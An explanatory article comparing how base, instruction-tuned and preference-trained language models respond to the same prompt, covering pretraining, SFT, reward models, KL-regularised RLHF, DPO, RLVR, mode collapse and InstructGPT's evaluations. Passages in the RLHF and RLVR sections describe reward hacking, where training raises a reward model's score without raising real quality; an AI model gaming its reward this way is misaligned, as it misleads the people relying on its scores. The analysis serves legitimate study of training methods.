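# How base, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained language models differ when given the same prompt

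## The three kinds of model and what it means to give them the same prompt

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and it writes by repeating that computation. Developers build the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in stages, each of which continues training the network from the previous one. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of web pages, books and code to produce a base model. Further training on example instructions with good answers produces an instruction-tuned model. Another round, which favours the answers people prefer, produces what is usually called an RLHF-trained model, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Giving all three the same prompt means typing the same words into each. Their responses differ in whether they carry out the instruction, and also in style,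 variety, accuracy and confidence.

### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words but sometimes fragments of words or single characters. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm selects by frequency. During pretraining, the network processes a passage and assigns every token in this vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A base model is trained only on this task, called next-token prediction.

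Software generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token from the network's probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. Because each draw is random, the same model can produce different texts from the same prompt. Output diversity measures how much those texts differ.

Two settings change a token's chance of being picked. One is temperature, which widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1, they have roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5. At 0.1 the leading token takes about 99.9 per cent, so repeated runs come out nearly identical. Temperatures above 1 give unlikely tokens more of a chance.

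The other setting, top-p, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With p at 0.8, the example keeps the tokens at 60 and 30 per cent and rescales them to 67 and 33 per cent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method because a model's estimates are least reliable in the long tail of improbable tokens, and drawing from the whole tail produces degenerate text. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probabilities are spread, while top-p can keep anywhere from one to around a thousand. Always choosing the most probable wording doesn't solve the problem either, because it produces text that is less varied than human writing. A comparison that runs one model at temperature 0.1 and another at 1 therefore changes the sampling as well as the model.

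### The stages after pretraining

Post-training is the collective name for everything that turns a base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a much smaller, more selective set of texts, which pair instructions with good answers. It is usually called instruction tuning when the instructions cover many kinds of task.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgments of whole answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. It usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the one that RLHF started from.

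Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but trains the model on them directly, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

### One prompt, two outputs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, beside those of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after SFT and RLHF. One prompt is a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece.

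GPT-3 produced three more writing exercises, also in French. One asks for a story about a child who ends up inside a tale of the gods, another for a young man's adventure in a distant age, and the last for a story about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. None of them mentions a frog, and GPT-3 didn't write a story. InstructGPT wrote one about a lost and exhausted frog whose only aim is to reach ancient Greece. The frog jumps into a time machine and is soon hurrying past the little inns of the ancient city.

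GPT-3's output is a good prediction of text. A web page that contains a bare instruction to write a story may well be a teacher's list of exercises, in which case the next line is likely to be another exercise rather than the story. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

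A base model's output sometimes looks like a web page. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reproduces what Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small base model from the French company Mistral, produced when instructed to list three causes of World War I. The output is laid out like a homework-help site, with user names and ID numbers, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for answers, but it contains no causes of the war.

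Each output in these printed pairs is a single sample, so it may not show what the model usually does. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, although they did not choose among the outputs. For another prompt, which asks what a list does in a piece of code, they show GPT-3 producing four multiple-choice options and no answer, but they add that GPT-3 does answer that question about half the time.

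The form of the prompt matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares how two models respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The models are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training the Llama base model. Both name George W. Bush. The base model then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009, while Tülu 3 adds Bush's dates in office and stops. Pretraining prepares a model to complete sentences, so here the base model gets the fact right and mainly fails to stop.

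### What counts as the same prompt

The frog prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it gives an instruction but no worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, distinguishes this from one-shot prompting, which gives one example, and few-shot prompting, which in the paper typically meant putting 10 to 100 examples before the question. None of these changes the model's weights, because the examples are only more text for the model to continue. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3 per cent zero-shot to 68.0 with one example and 71.2 with several.

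Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot condition was sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people. Someone told only to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what the table should contain. A base model has the further problem that a bare instruction doesn't show that an answer should come next in the document. A few solved examples do show this. Zero-shot comparisons therefore test the base model where it is weakest, but they also match the way most people use a chatbot.

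The chat template is the set of markers that wraps a user's message and signals where the assistant's reply begins. In Lambert's worked example, a system message carries standing instructions (to talk like a pirate), the user's question follows, and a final marker opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates text until it produces the marker that closes the turn. Different model families use different markers. A base model normally receives only the raw text. The New Mexico demonstration, for example, used the template for the instruction-tuned Ministral but not for the base version. "The same prompt" therefore usually means that the user's words are the same, even though the two models receive different token sequences.

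### From GPT-3 to current recipes

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, users who wanted useful work from it had to write a prompt whose natural continuation was what they wanted. A year later, two groups tried changing the model instead. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and tuned it on 62 existing datasets that they had rewritten as instructions, with ten wordings for each dataset. They called the result FLAN and tested it only on kinds of task they had kept out of the tuning.

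On English-to-French translation, instruction tuning helped about as much as putting five examples in the prompt. The base model scored 11.2 with no examples and 31.5 with five on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, while FLAN averaged 32.9 with no examples. Tuning helped much less on tasks that already looked like ordinary text to continue. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, many of which were in the form of unfinished sentences. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) applied a similar method to a smaller model, T0, which often outperformed models many times its size.

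FLAN and T0 learned from academic datasets, which lean towards tasks that a computer can grade. InstructGPT learned largely from prompts that OpenAI's customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues classed about 57 per cent of those prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent as classification or question answering. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on OpenAI's paid interface. ChatGPT followed late that year with nearly the same training method.

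The later stages arrived quickly. Lambert dates the DPO paper to May 2023 and the first successful models trained with DPO to that autumn. His team coined the name RLVR for Tülu 3 in late 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek then made the method famous with its reasoning model R1. SFT, then DPO, then RLVR is now a common sequence, particularly among models whose makers publish their recipes, but it is not universal. Several large models of 2026, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, add on-policy distillation, in which a final model trains on text it generates itself and learns from a group of specialist models. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full recipes.

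People still often use "RLHF-trained" loosely for any model that has been through its last stage of training. Lambert's book introduces Tülu 3's answer about the president as the work of a model trained with RLHF "and other post-training tools". Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, so it is not an RLHF model under the strict definition, which requires reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human preferences. A finding about "RLHF models" may therefore concern DPO, RLVR or some mixture, and readers can tell which only from the training recipe.

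### Two questions a comparison can ask

Someone choosing a model for a job wants to know which released model writes better, so it makes sense to run each one as its developer intends, with its own template and recommended settings. If one model is larger or was trained on better data, that is part of what the user gets.

To learn what a given stage of training caused, a researcher has to keep everything except that stage fixed. The best models to compare come from a lineage, a series of checkpoints (saved copies of a model at successive points in training) that descend from the same base model. Comparing the checkpoint just before DPO with the one just after it comes close to isolating DPO's effect.

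The FLAN paper contains both kinds of comparison. Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, which is useful to someone choosing between the two but is weak evidence about instruction tuning, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and maker. The comparison of FLAN with LaMDA-PT is better evidence, although the prompts differed. Wei and colleagues gave the base model the prompts written for GPT-3 because they thought plain instructions did not suit an untuned model. In the frog story example, GPT-3 and InstructGPT share an architecture and a pretraining run, but InstructGPT also went through both SFT and RLHF. Without an output from the SFT checkpoint, nobody can tell which of the two stages removed the extra writing exercises.

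Whether a researcher can investigate the causal question depends on what the developer releases. Barolo sorts models into proprietary ones, whose makers decide what to disclose, open-weight ones, which anyone can run but whose training data stay private, and a few fully open ones, which come with data, code and checkpoints. An open-weight release may not include the model's earlier versions. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the release of data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three lines of models trained from the family's 7-billion-parameter base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT first.

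Even with a complete lineage, comparing the models shows the effects of the training stages only in the order that lineage used. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, DPO comes directly after SFT. In Apertus 1.5, a fully open Swiss model, DPO comes after a round of reinforcement learning, so a change measured across the DPO stage in one family may not appear in the other.

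## How each training stage changes the probabilities of possible texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and each stage of training shifts probability from some texts to others. In the frog example, pretraining seems to have left GPT-3 quite likely to add more writing exercises, and OpenAI's later training moved much of that probability to stories. Each stage uses different evidence to determine which texts become more likely. Pretraining uses ordinary documents, the next stage uses written answers, and the last uses people's comparisons or an automatic check.

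A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Below, π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y after prompt x, and all logarithms are natural.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining minimises this loss over a huge body of text:

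$$L_{\text{pretrain}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 40 per cent of pages that begin in a certain way continue with another exercise, the best probability for another exercise is 0.4.

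An ideal base model would therefore reproduce the whole range of its training text, including the parts nobody wants in an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers on the subject.

SFT uses the same loss but counts only the answer:

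$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model still reads the prompt x, but, as Lambert explains, the training software masks the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users will type. The adjustments are also smaller than in pretraining. OLMo 2's peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 30 times lower in SFT.

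To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors also wrote nearly nine in ten of those prompts, because GPT-3's users did not often send it plain instructions. The researchers trained the model on these answers for 16 passes. The loss on answers held back from training indicated overfitting after the first pass. Further passes still improved both the model's reward-model scores and people's ratings, so predicting demonstrations well is evidently a different goal from writing answers that people like.

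SFT has some built-in protection for variety. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions, p and q, is zero when they match and positive otherwise. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising this divergence when p is the distribution of the demonstrations and q is the model's. Researchers call this direction forward KL. It heavily penalises a model for dropping a kind of answer that appears in the demonstrations. Suppose a fifth of the demonstrations for some prompt are poems. If the model's probability of writing a poem falls to 1 per cent, the divergence is at least 0.43, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

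This protects only the kinds of answers that appear in the demonstrations. InstructGPT's contractors wrote one answer per prompt, so the training data seldom included the range of good answers to a request.

### The reward model

For the next step, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from SFT models. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluations.

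The reward model learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training minimises

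$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor ranked higher. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so only differences carry information.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that if one answer would win more than half of its comparisons with another, it must therefore have the higher reward. So no set of rewards can fit a group of people in which most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A.

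OpenAI built its reward model from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. It used this model for InstructGPT at every size, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. To test how well reward models generalise to new people, OpenAI split its contractors into five groups, trained on comparisons from four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 per cent by those in the held-out group. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor's choice would have.

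Nothing in this step changes how the language model writes. Its only product is the scorer.

### Reward minus a penalty

RLHF then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty relative to the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets its strength. The model being trained comes first in the divergence, so this is the reverse KL.

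The training program draws a prompt, samples an answer and has the reward model score it. For each token, the program subtracts a penalty that grows as the token becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes answers that did better than expected more likely, while limiting the size of each step. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts and 256,000 sampled answers, about eight per prompt, and set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.02.

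Plain PPO made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. To limit this decline, the team added a third term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, weighted by a coefficient of 27.8. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in their paper normally means the PPO-ptx model. Its last training stage therefore combined RLHF with continued pretraining.

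The gap between the published SFT and InstructGPT results partly reflects a difference between two SFT runs. The SFT model whose results the paper reports was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while the reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in.

### The probabilities that maximise the objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains perhaps the shortest route to it. For a single prompt, write the objective as one sum:

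$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since r(y) equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

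The first term of J does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is largest exactly when π equals π*. This best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose, for example, that a model can open the frog's story in only four ways: at a pond, in a time machine, in a temple or in a dream.

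| Opening | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Time machine | 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Temple | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Dream | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| *Effective number of openings* | | *3.6* | *2.8* | *1.2* |

With β at 1, the time machine opening has a weight of 0.3 × e², or 2.22. The four weights add up to 3.95, so its new probability is 2.22/3.95, or 0.56. (Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) The effective number of openings is the exponential of the entropy, $-\sum p \log p$. It would be 4 if all four openings were equally likely and 1 if only one occurred.

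How much a model gains by keeping its outputs varied depends on β. At β = 1, a model that always wrote the time-machine opening would score 0.80 on the objective, compared with 1.20 for the unchanged reference model and 1.37 for the optimum. At β = 0.25, the same model would score 1.70 against the optimum's 1.71, so giving up variety lowers the score by only 0.01.

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 was far smaller than either. With a β this small, a slight preference among contractors can become a strong tendency in the model's output. A reward gap of 0.1 means that people would choose the better answer about 52.5 per cent of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.02, that gap multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by e⁵, or about 148. This calculation leaves out the pretraining term, which changes the optimum, and training on 256,000 sampled answers may not have brought the model very close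 to the optimum.

The same multiplication applies to the reward model's mistakes. If it overrates an answer by 0.1, the error multiplies that answer's odds at the optimum by 148. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, in general, the harm from an imperfect reward model grows as the KL penalty shrinks. Inflating the odds of overrated answers is one form of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure.

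### How DPO reaches for the same optimum

DPO starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the model being trained in place of π*:

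$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here Δ(y) is the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability between the reference model and the model being trained.

This works for the story openings. At β = 1, the time machine's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.56, a change of 0.63 in its logarithm. The pond's fell from 0.40 to 0.28, a change of −0.37. The two changes differ by 1, exactly the gap between the openings' rewards. A model's differences from its reference model therefore amount to a set of rewards, which DPO fits directly to people's choices.

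Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model's text could degenerate.

RLHF and DPO can produce different models in practice, even though they share an optimum in theory. RLHF keeps sampling new answers from the model and scoring them, while standard DPO learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs. The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. The lost probability then goes to texts that nobody compared. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that the DPO loss is flat at the RLHF optimum,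 but does not prove that this is the loss's lowest point.

### RLVR replaces the scorer

RLVR can keep the same objective and replace the reward model with a program that scores answers. Typically, a correct maths answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this, samples several answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

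With only two possible rewards the optimum is simple. If the reference model solves a problem with probability q, the best model solves it with probability

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

If the reference solves a problem one time in five, the optimum solves it 40 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. But if the reference solves it once in a million attempts, the optimum at β = 0.1 still solves it only about 2 per cent of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on the whole distribution, in either direction, always leaves some shortfall of this kind. Based on these figures, the shortfall seems to matter most for problems the reference almost never solves.

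That is a reason to weaken the penalty, and some developers drop it altogether. Without it, the objective is the average reward, so every mixture of correct answers scores the same, whether the model uses one method or twenty. The details of the training run then determine which mixture the model ends up with. Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that the penalty holds back new ways of reasoning, but that removing it invites reward hacking.

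RLVR contributes more to some finished models than to others. In Lambert's account, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek gave RLVR a much larger role in R1, but R1's outputs also reflect SFT on a model's own best answers. DeepSeek sampled answers from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, filtered them into about 800,000 SFT examples, and fine-tuned on those before a final round that combined automatic checks with reward models.

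### Why the penalty may not preserve variety

Rafailov and colleagues stated the usual view in 2023: the KL penalty maintains variety and keeps a model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, disagree. They argue that the objective's own optimum is often narrow, so a model can lose variety because training worked. ("Mode collapse" is the field's name for output that shrinks to one or a few kinds.)

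Their argument rests on the ratio between two answers at the optimum, where Z cancels again:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, setting β to 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this setting as common. A reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so a weak penalty puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

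If two answers earn equal rewards, as two correct answers do under RLVR, the exponential becomes 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays where it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the table, the pond remains twice as likely as the temple in every column. A correct but unusual solution that starts out a thousand times less likely than the standard one stays that way. Strictly speaking, this is a failure to restore variety, not a loss of it, but GX-Chen and colleagues count it as collapse because they call a model varied only if all of its high-reward answers are likely.

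To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across several penalty strengths and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The experiment demonstrates collapse convincingly but fits the theory less well, because the two numbers should keep their original proportions at the optimum. Unless those proportions were already extremely lopsided, something in training must have pushed the model further than the formula requires.

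Their remedy changes the rewards. It uses a common, good answer as an anchor and sets the reward of every other good answer so that it is as likely as the anchor at the optimum. For the story openings at β = 1, if a reward of at least 1 counts as good, the pond, the time machine and the temple each have a probability of 0.32. The effective number of openings rises from 2.8 at the ordinary optimum to 3.3. The average original reward drops from 1.54 to 1.29 because the best opening no longer has an advantage over the other good ones.

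*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty rules out collapse, since any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it looks like the opposite, because the remaining probability can be very small. At β = 0.25 the dream opening survives, but a reader would have to sample about ten thousand stories to expect to see it once.

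Researchers disagree more sharply about the direction of the divergence. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the lost diversity to reverse KL. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so the penalty for leaving out a good answer is small. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also point to the choice of divergence in trying to explain why RLVR often improves a model's first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

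GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target. A single bell curve cannot match two separate peaks, so it either fits one or spreads across both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks under either direction, and the result then depends on the shape of the target.

Switching the penalty to forward KL also changes the target, but does not reliably spread probability over more texts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the forward version also collapses once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. For the story openings at β = 0.25, the time machine has a probability of 0.85 under the forward penalty and 0.96 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.05, its probability under the forward penalty also exceeds 0.96. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes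 the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which any KL penalty can only oppose.

The reply from GX-Chen and colleagues assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward achievable at each distance from the starting model, for a summarisation model with 1 billion parameters and a safety-trained one with 7 billion. The best PPO and GRPO runs from an extensive search of settings fell far below that limit, while sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to it. If trained models stop that far from the optimum, the final model still depends on the path training takes, and could also depend on the direction of the divergence.

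The theory therefore predicts the direction of training's effect better than its size for a given model. In GX-Chen and colleagues' own test on open-ended creative questions, ordinary GRPO raised the reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 10.9 to 14.8, but the average number of distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of about 0.25.

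## Whether the model carries out the instruction

The most obvious effect of post-training for users is that the model does what they ask. A base model given only an instruction sometimes does the task but often just continues the text, as GPT-3 did with the frog prompt.

### How base models fail

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, tested the largest GPT-3 on 119 language tasks with 100 inputs each, giving it a description of each task but no examples. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping. Its average ROUGE-L score was 6.8 out of 100. ROUGE-L measures how much of an output matches the wording of a reference answer in the same order, so a good answer followed by extra text scores badly. The researchers had set no rule for cutting the output off. T5-LM, a base model about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, scored 25.7. GPT-3's low score therefore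 probably came partly from running on, and not only from a lack of ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 52,000 instructions with answers, which GPT-3 had generated itself from 175 human-written examples. Its score rose to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model fine-tuned on human-written answers. One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found only 58 per cent of the answers acceptable, but training on answers of this quality was still enough to make GPT-3 respond to instructions.

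Ouyang and colleagues printed samples that show how a base model can extend a prompt. One prompt defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request, and never wrote the sentence. Another prompt asks for two bullet points, one on a good trend in the job market and one on a bad trend, and ends with a news article. GPT-3 continued the article for three paragraphs, including a quotation from an economist. InstructGPT attempted both tasks but was wordy. It restated the definition first, and its bullet points began by repeating the request. OpenAI sampled InstructGPT at temperature 1 and GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3's text was poor at high temperatures.

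Sometimes a base model does the task and then keeps writing. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which GPT-3 summarized an article about a £140,000 handbag, then added a question about the article's main idea, like one in a school comprehension exercise. The smallest GPT-3 in the study, with 350 million parameters, consistently returned nothing when the prompt contained five worked examples of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

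Chat markers can make a base model's output worse, because models learn how to use the markers in post-training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small recent base model, produced gibberish when the prompt was wrapped in a chat template. The researchers had to give it plain text instead.

### InstructGPT's human evaluation

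To evaluate InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors compared each model's outputs with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-3 did worst. Putting worked examples before the prompt helped a good deal, SFT helped more, and RLHF helped most. To choose the examples, two researchers each spent an hour searching for the most effective set, and the team kept the set that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

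In direct comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time (±3 points), and 71 per cent of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On these prompts, they evidently cared more about whether a model attempted the right task than about any advantage of being a hundred times larger, so their preference doesn't mean that the small model knew more.

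InstructGPT won about 73 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model, which suggests how much RLHF itself contributed. The comparison doesn't isolate RLHF's effect perfectly, because the RLHF run started from a different SFT checkpoint. The choice of training examples also mattered. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the academic datasets behind FLAN and T0, and the resulting models won only 30 and 27 per cent of their comparisons with the SFT model. Contractors rated them about as highly as GPT-3 given worked examples.

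The preference for InstructGPT held across two styles of prompt and two groups of judges. The original prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because they came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, who had learned that they could simply ask for things. The team also compared the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which were mostly not phrased as instructions. The results were similar, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way, but they came from the same suppliers as the first group.

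The contractors also answered specific questions about each output. InstructGPT attempted the wrong task less often than GPT-3 and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it invented information in 21 per cent of outputs, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Some of this improvement may come from following the instruction, because a model that continues an article instead of summarising it will almost inevitably add new information.

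InstructGPT still had trouble when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also answered a Swedish version of the frog prompt mostly in English. GPT-3 responded in Swedish, but again with writing exercises.

### Instructions to be polite and to be offensive

The toxicity tests in the same paper also measure whether models follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 unfinished passages, many of them unpleasant, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. With no instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored almost the same, 0.231 and 0.234. When the models were told to be polite, respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.196, while GPT-3's barely changed, at 0.233. OpenAI summarised the difference as about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs.

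The opposite instruction, to use maximally biased and offensive language, raised GPT-3's toxicity score to 0.285 and InstructGPT's to 0.400. The SFT model changed much less, scoring 0.211 with no instruction, 0.199 when told to be polite and 0.256 when told to be offensive. In this test, RLHF therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to both instructions, and InstructGPT's lower toxicity depended on its being told to be polite.

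Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic of the models compared, but they also liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing degenerate or very short text, and writing almost nothing can make a model look safe on such a test.

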